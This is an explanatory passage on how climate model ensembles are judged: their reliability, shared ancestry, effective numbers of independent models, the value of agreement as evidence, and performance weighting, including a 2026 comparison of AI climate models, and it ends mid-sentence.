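The second reading can be tested with a rank histogram, a tool from weather forecasting. If nine models each give a value for average rainfall at one place, sorting those values from lowest to highest leaves ten slots for the observed rainfall: one below them all, eight between neighbours and one above them all. The histogram is a bar chart of how often the observation falls into each slot across many places. If the truth behaves like a tenth model, it is equally likely to land in each slot, and the bars are roughly level. If the ensemble is too narrow, the observations fall outside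 it too often and the chart is U-shaped. If it is too wide, the middle bars are tallest, and if most models are too wet or too dry, the chart slopes.

Level bars mean that the ensemble is "reliable" in the technical sense that events with a forecast probability of 30%, for example, happen 30% of the time. Annan explains this in his blog post *reliability of ipcc ar4 cmip3 ensemble* (2010). He also describes a study in which he and Hargreaves tested temperature, air pressure and rainfall in CMIP's third phase and found the ensemble reasonably reliable on large scales.

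Yokohata and colleagues extended the test to clouds and radiation, and compared two many-model ensembles with four ensembles that each varied the parameters of a single model. The many-model ensembles were broadly reliable, if somewhat too wide. The single-model ensembles did well on temperature and rainfall, but some were too narrow for air pressure or for the sunlight that the planet reflects under clear skies. An ensemble can therefore be wide enough for one quantity and too narrow for another. The single-model results also depended heavily on which model was used. Versions of the Japanese model MIROC had climate sensitivities of about 4°C to 10°C, and versions of the American model CAM about 2°C to 3°C. These ranges do not overlap, so no number of extra CAM runs of that sort would have produced the sensitivities found with MIROC.

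The many-model ensemble came out slightly too wide, while Tebaldi and Knutti had expected it to be too narrow. These don't conflict, because the test concerns the present climate and Tebaldi and Knutti were writing about the future. Modellers can use decades of observations to correct a model's rainfall, but they have no observations to correct its response to future carbon dioxide levels. Hargreaves (2011) similarly cautions that passing the test means only that the data do not rule out the second reading, and that a test on modern data does not show how far the reliability extends to projections.

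### AI climate models that agree too closely

A recent comparison of AI climate models shows how a varied set of models can have little spread. AI climate models learn from records of past weather, whereas ordinary climate models solve physical equations, and some models do both. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) describes the first AI Model Intercomparison Project, which copies the design of AMIP, the 1990 atmosphere comparison. Six groups entered eight models, all trained on data for 1979 to 2014 from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a forecasting model. Each model then simulated the atmosphere up to 2024 five times, with observed sea temperatures and sea ice as inputs. The rules excluded carbon dioxide from the inputs because it rises so steadily that a model could use it to identify the date and memorise when major events such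 as El Niños happened.

The AI models reproduced the average climate well. *Introducing AIMIP* (Henn, 2026) reports that the best had half the error of a conventional model in quantities such as near-surface air temperature. But some of the AI models underestimated the warming of recent decades.

In November 2026 Landsberg and colleagues published the first systematic study of the spread. They compared five of the AI models with five physical models from CMIP6 over 1979 to 2014. They had dropped one entry that was a coarser copy of another, and two of a type whose natural variability was far too weak. First they subtracted each model's own long-term average at every location, so that a model which was always too warm would not add to the spread. The variance between runs of the same model then gave natural variability, and the variance between the models' averages gave the differences between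 models. The monthly figures were:

| | AI models | Physical models |
|---|---|---|
| **Natural variability** | | |
| Air temperature over land (°C²) | 2.37 | 2.84 |
| Moisture in the lower atmosphere (mm²) | 1.96 | 2.01 |
| Height of the 500 hPa pressure level (m²) | 1,167 | 1,294 |
| **Differences between models** | | |
| Air temperature over land (°C²) | 0.73 | 2.18 |
| Moisture in the lower atmosphere (mm²) | 0.54 | 1.40 |
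| Height of the 500 hPa pressure level (m²) | 296 | 428 |

For temperature, the AI models differed from one another only a third as much as the physical models did, and even that figure is too high. An average of five runs still contains a fifth of the natural variability, which this method counts as a difference between models. A fifth of the AI models' natural variability of 2.37 is 0.47, so by this estimate about two thirds of their apparent disagreement is noise, compared with about a quarter for the physical models.

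Landsberg and colleagues also compared both ensembles with ERA5, using a method similar to the rank histogram. On monthly data, the AI ensemble was slightly too narrow and the physical ensemble was too wide by a larger margin. The comparison favours the AI models because they were trained on ERA5. For yearly temperatures, however, the physical ensemble's spread was about right and the AI ensemble's was clearly too narrow. Some of the physical models' disagreement comes from errors in how they simulate the seasons, so a wider spread is not necessarily better.

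The AI models had varied designs, including several kinds of neural network and a hybrid with a conventional physical core. The study's explanation for their agreement is that they had all learned the same seasonal cycle from ERA5. If that is right, a sixth design trained on the same data would add very little to the ensemble's spread.

AIMIP also had the groups test their models beyond the training data by warming the whole sea surface by 2°C. The variance between the five models' temperatures roughly doubled, from 0.73 to 1.42. In two of the project's models, including one of the five, the air near the ground cooled over much of the world's land, which makes no physical sense.

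## What climate models share, and what their agreement proves

The AI models in AIMIP probably agreed closely because they were all trained on ERA5. Physical climate models are not trained on one dataset, but their builders read the same papers, copy one another's code and check their work against the same observations. Two models can therefore agree because both are right or because both contain the same mistake. If they share a mistake, as RealClimate (2018) warned, their common result may reflect nothing about the real world.

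### How models come to resemble one another

A climate model contains programs for the atmosphere, ocean, land and ice, and each program contains smaller pieces, such as the code that calculates radiation. Programmers can often move these pieces from one model to another. They can also copy a whole model, develop the copy separately and give it a new name. Kuma, Bender and Jönsson (2022), in *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity*, point out that people who only use the output may then assume that the renamed copy is an independent model.

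The most easily obtained code spreads furthest, and it is not necessarily the best. The American Community Climate Model (CCM) and its successors have public source code, and groups in China, Norway, Italy, South Korea and Taiwan have built on them. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) licenses its model to many European centres. The Canadian climate centre and the French institute IPSL keep their code private, and few outside groups use it.

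Modelling groups can share a formula without sharing code. If one team publishes a parameterisation of thunderstorms, programmers elsewhere can write their own version from the paper, and any flaw in the formula will be in both programs even if they have no lines in common. Scientists who change jobs also take their preferred formulas with them. Most centres have similar amounts of computing power, so they use similar grids and have to approximate the same processes.

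Tuning is another reason models resemble each other. Centres adjust their models to match the same few decades of observations, so an error in those records can push many models in the same direction. Tuning also makes agreement about the past less impressive. Jewson and Hawkins (2009), in *CMIP3 ensemble spread, model similarity, and climate prediction uncertainty*, argue that modellers have put so much effort into matching the past climate that a good match does not indicate how well a model will predict the future.

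### Family trees from output and from code

In *Climate model genealogy*, Masson and Knutti (2011) built a family tree from the models' output. They measured how much each pair of models differed, in control runs, in the way temperature or rainfall varied over space and time. A clustering program then joined the two most similar models, treated them as one, and repeated this until every model was on the tree. Models from the same institution ended up close together, as did successive versions of one model and models that shared an atmosphere component.

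Two years later, *Climate model genealogy: Generation CMIP5 and how we got there* (Knutti, Masson and Gettelman, 2013) found that most models in the fifth phase of CMIP were strongly tied to their predecessors, and that some also shared ideas and code with other models. But the new models agreed better with observations than the older ones, and the worst models had disappeared, so some of the similarity may come from groups keeping what works.

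Kuma and colleagues instead traced the history of the code. They searched scientific papers, CMIP's records and modelling centres' websites for the ancestry of 167 models, 114 of which had taken part in the third, fifth or sixth phase of CMIP. They focused on the atmosphere component because clouds cause most of the disagreement about climate sensitivity. They defined a family as all the models descended from the same oldest ancestor. They counted 14 families from 38 institutes or groups of institutes in their 2022 draft. They identified 12 main families in the final version, which Kuma (2023) summarised in a presentation.

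The families differ greatly in size. The three largest in CMIP6 were CCM with 32 entries, ECMWF with 27 and HadAM, the family of the Met Office's models, with 12. (An entry is a version or configuration of a model, not a repeated simulation.) Together they made up about 70% of the ensemble, compared with 52% for the three largest families in CMIP5 and 50% in CMIP3. These figures understate the concentration, because CCM and ECMWF share an ancestor from the early 1980s. Kuma and colleagues counted them separately because both have since become large and diverse, but combined they account for more than half of the CMIP6 entries.

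Whether relatives behave alike depends on the family:

| Family | CMIP6 models analysed | Climate sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| CCM | 17 | Spread widely around the ensemble average |
| ECMWF | 14 | Spread widely around the ensemble average |
| HadAM | 6 | All above average |
| UCLA | 5 | All below average |
| IPSL | 3 | All above average |

CESM2 and NorESM2-LM both belong to the CCM family, despite having sensitivities of 5.2°C and 2.5°C. The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2024), a Canadian research service, explains in a brief on the study that a group which borrows a component must retune it to work with the rest of its model, which can change its behaviour substantially. The consortium also attributes the rise in average climate sensitivity from CMIP5 to CMIP6 mainly to the six HadAM models and about as many from the CCM family. Counting each family equally would lower the CMIP6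 average by about 0.25°C.

### What it means for models to be independent

Scientists need to know whether a second model adds to the evidence from the first, but family trees only describe how models are related. *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles* (Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues, 2019) reviews several ways of defining independence, based on ancestry, output or statistics.

Two models are independent by ancestry if they share no code or components. In principle, researchers can check this before running the models. Abramowitz and colleagues describe a 2018 study by Julien Boé, who counted the components models shared and found that even one identical component made their results measurably more alike. But Boé had to rely on version numbers to decide which components were identical, and centres number their versions differently. Much of the code is also closed to outsiders.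 *Code accessibility and code quality across phases of the models* (García-Rodríguez, Rodeiro-Iglesias and Añel, 2025) examines access to the code in every phase of CMIP and calls for public repositories.

If we measure how much models share by their ancestry, we also count sharing that does no harm. For example, a climate model shouldn't violate the Navier-Stokes equations just to differ from other models. Abramowitz and colleagues argue that models should agree wherever observations settle how a process works, and should differ only where observations leave room for doubt or where every model has to approximate.

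Researchers can treat two models as independent if their outputs differ enough. This method requires no access to code, and researchers can include the observations as if they were another model. But two models may produce similar results because both are close to the truth, and two very different models may produce the same temperatures through different mechanisms. Output also does not reliably reveal ancestry. Kuma and colleagues cite an experiment by Remmers and others, who built river and rainfall models from interchangeable parts so that they knew exactly how the models were related. They could not recover the full family tree from the results.

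Annan and Hargreaves (2017), in *On the meaning of independence in climate science*, complain that climate scientists have often mentioned independence but rarely defined it. They start from probability theory, in which two events A and B are independent if

P(A | B) = P(A)

If A and B are independent, learning that B happened does not change the probability of A. Suppose a scientist knows the general range of climate sensitivities in CMIP6 and then learns that one HadAM model's sensitivity is well above average. She should expect the next HadAM model's to be high too, so the two are dependent. In the CCM family, learning one model's sensitivity would help her much less in predicting another's, even though the models share code.

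The statistical definition is the most useful for judging agreement because it directly concerns how much can be inferred about one result from another. Its drawback is that the probabilities must be estimated. Ancestry and output can both help, but the estimates may differ between rainfall and climate sensitivity. Abramowitz and colleagues conclude that dependence is specific to each use of an ensemble, so no list of independent models can hold for every use.

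### The cost of a shared error

A little algebra shows how quickly shared errors reduce the value of extra models. Suppose that N models estimate the same quantity, that each model's error has variance s², and that the errors of any two models have a correlation of r. This happens if each error has two parts: one common to all the models, with variance rs², and one peculiar to that model, with variance (1 − r)s². When scientists average the models, the peculiar parts partly cancel but the common part remains. The variance of the average's error is therefore

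rs² + (1 − r)s²/N = s²(1 + (N − 1)r)/N

With fully independent errors it would be s²/N. The effective number of models is the number of independent models whose average would be equally accurate, which is

N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

For 30 models and a correlation of 0.3, the effective number is 30 divided by 9.7, or about 3.1. As N grows, the effective number approaches a ceiling of 1/r, which is about 3.3 here, so a thousand more models would add less than a quarter of one independent model.

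The common error also doesn't affect the spread, because it moves every model by the same amount. The expected variance among the models is only (1 − r)s², or 0.7s² in the example. To match the typical error of a single model, scientists would have to widen the spread by about 20% (a factor of 1/√0.7).

For 30 models, the formulas give these results, with the last two columns as percentages of a single model's typical error:

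| Correlation of errors | Effective number | Ceiling for any number of models | Spread among the models | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | None | 100% | 18% |
| 0.1 | 7.7 | 10 | 95% | 36% |
| 0.3 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 84% | 57% |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2 | 71% | 72% |
| 0.75 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 50% | 87% |

As the correlation between the models' errors rises, the models appear to agree better while their average gets worse. At 0.5, the spread and the average's error are almost equal. This is the case from the previous section, in which the truth behaves like one more draw from the same distribution as the models. The errors are then correlated even if the models have nothing in common, because every error is measured from the same true value, so a correlation of 0.5 doesn't prove copying. Above 0.5, the true value will often lie outside the spread.

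Ignoring the correlation can produce absurd precision. In *reliability of ipcc ar4 cmip3 ensemble*, Annan treated the climate sensitivities of the models in the IPCC's 2007 report as independent estimates scattered around the truth. The resulting 90% range was 2.7°C to 3.4°C. The IPCC's own range at the time was 2°C to 4.5°C, and it claimed less confidence in that range.

Jewson and Hawkins use the same correction for a slightly different purpose, to estimate how wide the range of possible future climates is. They treat the models as correlated samples from that range and divide the variance among them by 1 − r, where r is the correlation between models. They tried correlations of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 on projections of British temperatures from 15 models, and the highest of these doubles the standard deviation. In a second version they widened only the differences between models, because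 natural variability should be uncorrelated from one model to another.

They write that they have no real idea which correlation is right and that it could be as high as 0.99, which would make the range ten times as wide. They suggest estimating it from forecasts by tuning every model on data up to 1980 and predicting the years to 2010, then repeating this with data up to 1985, 1990 and so on to 2005. But that would give only six forecasts for five years ahead and one for thirty.

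### Measuring the effective number

For the present climate, researchers can directly measure how correlated the models' errors are. Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, did this for 24 models from CMIP's third phase. They compared each model's averages for 1979 to 1999 with observations, for 35 quantities including temperature, rainfall, cloud and wind. This gave them a map of each model's errors for every quantity and season, scaled by how much the observed climate varies at each place.

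The models' error maps looked much alike. The average correlation between two models' errors was roughly 0.2 to 0.6, depending on the quantity. For winter rainfall, even the model least like the others had a correlation of 0.52 with the ensemble's average error map.

Pennell and Reichler then removed the error pattern common to all the models, to see whether any likeness was left. One of their two methods uses the eigenvalues of the table of correlations between models. These are numbers, here called v, that measure how much of the errors each distinct pattern accounts for. The effective number is

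(v₁ + v₂ + … + v_N)² / (v₁² + v₂² + … + v_N²)

If all the error maps are unrelated, every eigenvalue is 1 and the formula gives N. If the maps are identical, one eigenvalue equals N, the rest are zero, and the formula gives 1. For the 24 models, the formula gave about 7.5 and the second method gave about 9. Twelve models contained about three quarters of the ensemble's information. A 25th model would have added 1% to 1.5%, compared with about 4% if all the models had been independent.

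When Pennell and Reichler left in the error common to all the models, the eigenvalue method gave only three to four effective models. Later papers usually quote the higher figures, but the lower one is more relevant to whether agreement is evidence of truth, because shared error is the main reason the models might agree on something false. Some of that error may come from the observations, since a fault in a satellite record would make every model look wrong in the same way.

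These figures are not directly comparable with the 3.1 in the earlier example, because the eigenvalue formula counts distinct patterns of error, while the correlation formula measures how much averaging helps. If 24 models all had a correlation of 0.4 with one another, the eigenvalue formula would give about 5 and the correlation formula about 2.4. An effective number therefore means little unless its author says what it measures. It also depends on the climate variable. In Pennell and Reichler's results it ranged from about 3 to about 15, and was lowest for smooth, large-scale fields such as the temperature high in the atmosphere.

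Obviously related models explain only a small part of the shortfall. Nine pairs of models had significantly similar errors after the common error pattern was removed, and each pair came from one centre or shared code. Dropping one model from each of six such pairs raised the effective number of models by less than 10%. Most of the similarity must come from features common across the field, such as similar grids and parameterisations, and tracing shared code would miss much of it.

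Pennell and Reichler measured errors in how models simulate today's average climate. Models with similar errors may still respond differently to carbon dioxide. Pennell and Reichler think it reasonable to suspect that the similarity between models also narrows the range of projections, but their data cannot test this.

### The argument from agreement

Annan's blog post *Independence day* (2017) describes what the major models agree on. Rising carbon dioxide will warm the planet by around 0.2°C per decade, with faster warming at high latitudes, over land, at night and in winter. People who take this agreement as evidence are relying on an argument like this:

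1. The models agree on a result.
2. If the result were false, they would be unlikely to agree on it.
3. So the result is probably true.

The first step is usually easy to check. Dethier's *Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling* uses the philosopher Wendy Parker's definition, under which an ensemble agrees on a claim if every model's result implies it. For example, if all the models project warming of between 1.2°C and 1.4°C, they agree that it will be between 1°C and 1.5°C. The conclusion also depends on how plausible the result was to begin with, but most of the dispute is about the second step.

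Pirtle and colleagues (2010) take the strict view that "agreement without independence is not confirmatory". Parker has questioned the argument from agreement since 2011, and Dethier summarizes the reasons she gave in 2018. Today's models all leave out some processes that may matter, and they often simplify others in the same risky way, so when one model gets a prediction wrong, another is more likely to get it wrong too. Parker argues that nobody knows how much the models' results are worth as evidence on open questions about long-term change, so their agreement does not oblige scientists to become significantly more confident. She does not claim that the results count against what the models predict.

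Dethier replies that agreement can be good evidence even among related models. The argument uses likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio is the probability of some evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Multiplying the odds on a claim by this ratio gives the new odds. For several models, the combined ratio is

(product of the models' separate ratios) × (adjustment for similarity)

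The adjustment is less than 1 if the models would cluster more readily around a falsehood than around the truth.

In Dethier's example, each of ten models is only 1.5 times as likely to support a claim if the claim is true as if it is false. The ten ratios multiply to about 58. Dethier then supposes that the clustering is five times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true, which reduces the combined ratio to about 12. Someone who began with even odds should now be over 90% confident in the claim, even though the models are related and each provides only weak evidence.

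The weak point in Dethier's example is the factor of five. Dethier calls the example arbitrary but pessimistic, but it could be much more pessimistic. If the ten models were exact copies, the combined ratio would be 1.5, the same as for one model, and confidence would rise only from 50% to 60%. If they carried as much information as three independent models, roughly what a correlation of 0.3 implies, the ratio would be 1.5³, or about 3.4, and confidence would rise to 77%. Dethier is right that the models need not be independent for their agreement to count, but the strength of the evidence still depends on how similar they are, which Parker says nobody has measured.

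Dethier also argues that if the models were prone to agree on falsehoods, modellers would have noticed. They test the models heavily, and the ensemble's errors tend to be largest where the models disagree most. This argument is reasonable for quantities that scientists can observe, but less convincing for the climate's response to future carbon dioxide, which they cannot yet check.

### Which questions agreement can settle

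Even if Dethier's defence succeeds, it covers only questions whose possible answers exclude one another. Suppose every model has a climate sensitivity between 1.5°C and 4.5°C. Their agreement may be good evidence that the true value is inside that range rather than outside it. But the models also agree that it lies between 1°C and 5°C, and between −100°C and 100°C. Agreement alone gives no reason to prefer any of these ranges to the others, because every result within the narrowest is also within the wider ones.

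Other sciences avoid this problem when they know how accurate their instruments are. Dethier gives the example of Jean Perrin, who in the early twentieth century used several methods to estimate Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard quantity of a substance. Perrin knew roughly how large each method's error could be, so he could look for the range consistent with all of them. Climate scientists have no comparable error limits for their models' projections.

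Climate scientists mostly want to know which range of climate sensitivity to prefer, so agreement among models helps them little. Dethier notes that in 2013 the models' sensitivities ran from 2.1°C to 4.7°C, while the IPCC's likely range was 1.5°C to 4.5°C. Not all the models fell within the IPCC's range, and the IPCC had used other evidence to set it. Dethier thinks agreement may be more useful for questions the public asks, such as whether humans are warming the planet. For choosing between ranges, Dethier recommends statistical methods that use the models' whole distribution. Those methods still need an estimate of how the models' errors are correlated, so the difficulty with r remains.

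Elisabeth Lloyd, another philosopher of science, defends a different argument, in which agreement is only part of the evidence. Climate models differ in many ways but share a central mechanism, the trapping of heat by greenhouse gases. Scientists can also find separate evidence for many of a model's components, for example by checking its radiation code against laboratory measurements. If models with different, separately supported components all need greenhouse gases to reproduce the observed warming, that is evidence for the mechanism they share.

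Lloyd's argument avoids much of Parker's objection because it does not treat each model as independent evidence. It relies on the models sharing a central mechanism, and on evidence for their components that comes from outside the ensemble. The argument is strongest on the cause of past warming and much weaker on the size of future cloud feedbacks, because the cloud formulas lack that kind of outside support. Dethier observes that even Lloyd does not appear to use agreement between models to confirm claims about the future.

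### The tropical Pacific

Sea temperatures in the tropical Pacific make it harder to treat agreement among climate models as evidence that they are right. Trade winds push warm surface water west towards Indonesia, and cold water rises from below along the equator and off South America, so the west is normally several degrees warmer than the east. In most models, rising carbon dioxide warms the east more than the west, which reduces the difference. But in the four decades or so after 1980, the difference grew, because the west warmed while much of the east warmed very little or cooled slightly.

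Agreement among models ought to be most useful on a question with two mutually exclusive answers, such as whether the contrast will grow or shrink. Yet very few of the hundreds of available runs produced a trend like the observed one. Adding more models with the same formulas and forcing files would not have revealed this mismatch in advance.

The mismatch also affects estimates of climate sensitivity. Cool water in the eastern Pacific favours low clouds, which reflect sunlight. While the east stays cool relative to the west, the planet loses more heat for each degree of warming, so λ in the earlier equation is temporarily larger. An estimate of climate sensitivity based only on recent decades could therefore be too low if the east later warms faster.

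One possible explanation is natural variability. The Pacific swings between warmer and cooler states over decades, and a model's swings aren't expected to match the timing of the real ones. If so, the models may be right about the effect of carbon dioxide, and the observed trend includes an unusual natural fluctuation. But few model runs contain a fluctuation that large, so either the real trend was a rare event or the models' slow natural swings are too weak.

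Other explanations involve an error that the models share. Most models place the tongue of cold water along the equator too far west, which may distort their response to warming. In the real ocean, the water rising from below has not yet warmed much, and it may hold down temperatures in the east more than it does in the models.

The cause may also lie in the Southern Ocean, parts of which cooled during the same decades. Most models failed to simulate that cooling, perhaps because they leave out the growing flow of meltwater from the Antarctic ice sheet. When researchers make a model's Southern Ocean match the observed temperatures, some of the cooling spreads to the eastern tropical Pacific through winds and clouds. Errors in the shared forcing files, particularly in the data on polluting particles, are another possible cause.

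These causes may have acted together, and scientists disagree on how much each contributed. The causes have different consequences for the coming decades. If the trend was mostly a natural swing, the east should catch up, the low clouds there should thin, and global warming should speed up for a time. If rising cold water is the main cause, the strong contrast could last much longer. Meltwater from Antarctica would continue to cool the Southern Ocean as the ice sheet shrinks, so models that omit it could keep making the same error.

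## Weighting the models and checking them against observations

Until 2021, the IPCC's projections mostly gave every climate model equal weight. IPCC authors averaged the submitted models and used their spread as the uncertainty, an approach climate scientists call "model democracy" or "one model, one vote". A model that put the Pacific's cold water in the wrong place therefore usually counted as much as one that got it right, though a scientist who knew of the error could reasonably trust that model less.

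### The case against equal votes

Knutti (2010), in *The end of model democracy?*, explains the objection to equal voting with the example of a host planning a garden party. A host who has read one newspaper's forecast learns little from a second, because both rely on the same few weather models. The farmer next door may add something, and how much the host trusts him depends on how often he has been right. Equal voting counts repeated information as if it were new and ignores each source's track record.

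Knutti was nonetheless wary of weighting models by their performance. Nobody can yet check a projection for 2100, so scientists must score models on how well they simulate the present and the past. For most of the obvious measures, such as average temperature or rainfall, a model's score has little or no connection with what it projects. The choice of test also matters, since a model that simulates the Indian monsoon realistically may be poor at predicting Arctic sea ice.

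Knutti also worried that if outliers lose weight, weighting would favour models that resemble one another, even when the resemblance comes from a shared error. Modelling groups already have a reason to keep their results close to those of other groups on quantities that nobody can measure, such as climate sensitivity. He thought scientists would find it easier to agree on dropping a few models with obvious faults, such as a failure to conserve mass, than on which model is best.

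Others thought weighting the models equally was good enough. Annan's post *reliability of ipcc ar4 cmip3 ensemble* called it "a pretty reasonable starting point", because the truth seemed to lie towards the centre of the models' spread. Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle ‘hot models’* (2022), a guest article by climate scientists, agrees that equal weighting used to give a reasonable estimate of the uncertainty, because the models' sensitivities covered about the same range as the other evidence allowed. That stopped being true with CMIP6.

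### A rule that rewards skill and penalises copies

Sanderson, Wehner and Knutti (2017), in *Skill and independence weighting for multi-model assessments*, designed a set of weights for the fourth US National Climate Assessment. They wanted the result to change as little as possible if someone added a copy of an existing model, or a poor model. Brunner, Pendergrass and colleagues (2020), in *Reduced global warming from CMIP6 projections when weighting models by performance*, applied a rule of the same family to CMIP6. Each model's weight is proportional to

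exp(−D²/a²) / (1 + sum of exp(−S²/b²))

D is the model's distance from the observations, and S is its distance from another model. The sum runs over all the other models. The constants a and b set how strict each test is.

The numerator is 1 for a model that matches the observations perfectly and falls towards zero as the match gets worse. The denominator counts the model and its near-copies. An exact copy has S = 0 and adds 1 to the sum, while a very different model adds almost nothing.

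Suppose three models match the observations equally well and project 4°C, 4°C and 3°C of warming, but the first two are duplicates. Their plain average is 3.67°C. Under the rule, each duplicate has a 2 in the denominator of its weight and the third model has a 1, so the duplicates together count as much as the third model. The weighted average is 3.5°C.

Now suppose the duplicates match the observations perfectly, while the third model's distance from the observations equals a. The top of its fraction falls to 0.37, and the weighted average rises to 3.73°C, which is above the plain average. If the scientists double a, making the test of skill more lenient, the weighted average is 3.56°C. The projection therefore depends on the scientists' choice of a, which the observations do not determine.

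Sanderson and colleagues compare their rule with Bayesian model averaging, an older method that treats each model as a candidate for the truth. It starts with a prior probability for each model and updates it in proportion to how well the model explains the observations:

P(model | observations) ∝ P(observations | model) × P(model)

The projection is then an average weighted by the updated probabilities. This method gives more weight to more skilful models, but it doesn't by itself correct for copies. In the first example, three equal priors give 3.67°C again. Scientists could split one prior between the duplicates and get 3.5°C, but they would first have to know which models were duplicates and decide how much weight to take from models that are only partly related. The newer rule estimates this from the models' output.

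Removing the penalty for copies can make a multi-model average less accurate. Abramowitz and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Nadja Herger and others, which found that an average of models chosen only for their skill can perform worse than an average of models chosen at random. High-scoring models are often closely related and have similar errors, so averaging them cancels little of the error.

### What the weights did to CMIP6

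Brunner and colleagues weighted 33 CMIP6 models by comparing them with two reconstructions of the weather from 1980 to 2014. Half of each model's skill score came from the map of its warming trend, and the rest came from the patterns of temperature and air pressure and how much each varies from year to year.

The trend is the measure most closely related to future warming, but a score based on it alone would depend too much on chance. Repeated runs of one model, which differ only in natural variability, can have trends about as far apart as those of different models. Using several measures also makes a model less likely to get a large weight by matching one of them by chance, but the weights then narrow the projections less.

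The team used maps of average temperature and pressure to judge which models were copies. They set b from repeated runs of single models, since the rule should recognise those runs as copies. If b is too small, no model counts as a copy of another, and if it is too large, they all do. Either way, every model gets the same penalty, so the penalty can't separate copies from independent models.

They checked the penalty by entering a run of an existing model as if it were a new model. When they did this with the Japanese model MIROC6, which has few close relatives in the ensemble, the original's weight fell by almost half and the other models' weights did not change. With the German model MPI-ESM1-2-HR, the original's weight fell by only about 20%, because the ensemble already contained near-copies of it, and several of those lost weight too.

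The best-scoring model, GFDL-ESM4, received about four times an equal share of the weight, while three models each received less than a twentieth of an equal share. Under a scenario of very high emissions, weighting reduced the average projected warming between 1995–2014 and 2081–2100 from 4.1°C to 3.7°C. The range with a two-thirds chance of containing the outcome narrowed by 13%, to 3.1–4.6°C. Under low emissions, the average fell by only 0.1°C, to 1°C.

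In both scenarios the top of the range came down and the bottom hardly moved, because the models that lost the most weight were mainly those with a high transient climate response. The transient climate response is the warming at the time carbon dioxide has doubled in an experiment where it rises by 1% a year. It is lower than the equilibrium climate sensitivity because the ocean is still taking up heat. Weighting narrowed the two-thirds range for the transient response from 1.6–2.5°C to 1.6–2.2°C. Every model above 2.5°C received less than an equal share of the weight.

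Weights do not always make this much difference. In the US assessment, Sanderson and colleagues found that weighting had only a moderate effect on projected temperature and rainfall, partly because the adjustments for skill and for being unlike other models tended to offset each other.

### Treating one model as the truth

Scientists can't wait until 2100 to find out whether a set of weights improves a projection, so they test the weights against a simulated future. They treat one model's simulation of recent decades as if it were the observations and weight the other models by how well they match it. Then they compare the weighted projection with the first model's simulation of the future.

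Brunner and colleagues used this test to set a, which controls how strict the test of skill is. They chose the strictest value at which the stand-in's future fell within the middle 80% of the weighted projections 80% of the time. A stricter value would have made the ranges too narrow.

They then repeated the exercise with 27 models from the previous generation, CMIP5, leaving out the closest CMIP6 relatives of each. Weighting usually improved the projections, typically by 12% to 22% depending on the period and scenario, on a score that compares the whole range of projections with the outcome. In about 15% of cases it made the projection worse, by up to about 25%. In one of these cases, MIROC-ESM, weighting based on the model's simulated past gave more weight to models with less future warming, but MIROC-ESM later warmed more than the unweighted average.

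These are good odds if the real planet resembles the stand-ins, but the test can't show that it does. If nearly all models put the Pacific's cold water too far west, nearly all the stand-ins do too, and the test won't reveal the error. The 15% is better read as a minimum for the risk that weighting makes a real projection worse.

### Emergent constraints

Weights decide how much each model counts. An emergent constraint uses observations more directly. Researchers look for something measurable today that differs between models in step with a future change. They fit a line through the models,

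future change = p + q × present-day quantity

and put the observed value into the equation.

The best-known success concerns snow. When snow melts in spring, it uncovers darker ground, which absorbs more sunlight. The same thing happens as the climate warms, and models differ in how strong this feedback is. In 2006 Alex Hall and Xin Qu showed that in models where the land darkens a lot for each degree of spring warming, it also darkens a lot for each degree of climate change. Satellites can observe the spring change, so researchers can use it to estimate the long-term one. Knutti cites this as a case with both a strong relationship and a physical reason for it, and the relationship held in CMIP5 and CMIP6. However, it narrows the estimate of only one fairly small feedback and does little to narrow the estimate of climate sensitivity as a whole.

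Constraints on climate sensitivity itself have done much worse. In 2020 Manuel Schlund and colleagues tested 11 published constraints, most of them derived from CMIP5 models, on CMIP6 models. Nearly all became weaker, many of them much weaker, and their ranges for climate sensitivity widened by about half on average. All but one relied directly or indirectly on clouds, and modellers had changed their cloud formulas between the two phases, so a relationship that held across the CMIP5 models did not have to hold across the CMIP6 models.

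Some of the original relationships may have been coincidences. With 25 independent models, a correlation has to be above about 0.4 to pass the usual test of statistical significance. If the 25 carry only as much information as eight, which is roughly what Pennell and Reichler found for CMIP's third phase, the threshold is about 0.7. Researchers can also try many present-day quantities, and if they tried 100 that were unrelated to climate sensitivity, about five would pass the test by luck.

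The snow constraint has held up because the same process operates each spring and over a century of warming. Climate sensitivity combines many feedbacks, so few measurements bear on all of it in this way. A relationship between one type of cloud today and that cloud's own feedback is more credible than one that links the cloud directly to global warming.

### The problem of tuning

All these methods score models against the past climate, which modellers have already tuned them to match, so a good score may reflect only good tuning. Knutti notes that models have become better at reproducing today's climate, but their projections have not obviously converged. This is what one would expect if some of the improvement came from tuning.

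Two errors can also cancel. Polluting particles cool the planet, but scientists are unsure by how much. Knutti notes that models have matched the observed warming with different combinations of particle cooling and climate sensitivity. In an invented example, one model warms by 0.4°C for each watt per square metre of forcing and another by 0.6°C. The first calculates a forcing of 3 watts so far and the second, with more cooling from particles, calculates 2, so both show 1.2°C of past warming. Later in the century, when the air is cleaner and the forcing in both models has reached 5 watts, the first shows 2°C of warming and the second 3°C.

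Tuning has not made all models fit equally well. If it had, their skill scores would be nearly equal, but Brunner and colleagues' weights differ by a factor of about a hundred. Modellers adjust a limited number of settings to match a limited number of targets, so many other features of the record can still serve as partial tests. They also rarely tune to ancient climates, so a simulation of the last ice age is a more independent check.

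This reply works for rejecting models but not for endorsing them. A model that fails to match the record despite its builders' efforts probably has something wrong with it, but one that matches may have either the first or the second set of invented numbers above.

### How old projections turned out

The cleanest way to avoid the problem is to check projections against the years after they were published. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues did this for 17 projections of global temperature published from 1970 to 2001. They compared each one with the observed warming from its publication to 2017, or to the year the projection ended if that was earlier.

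Ten of the 17 were consistent with the observations, meaning they differed from them by no more than the margin of error. Four projected too much warming and three too little.

But a projection can fail because the modeller guessed future emissions wrongly. To separate the two kinds of mistake, Hausfather and colleagues calculated how much each model warmed for a given change in forcing, and did the same for the real planet:

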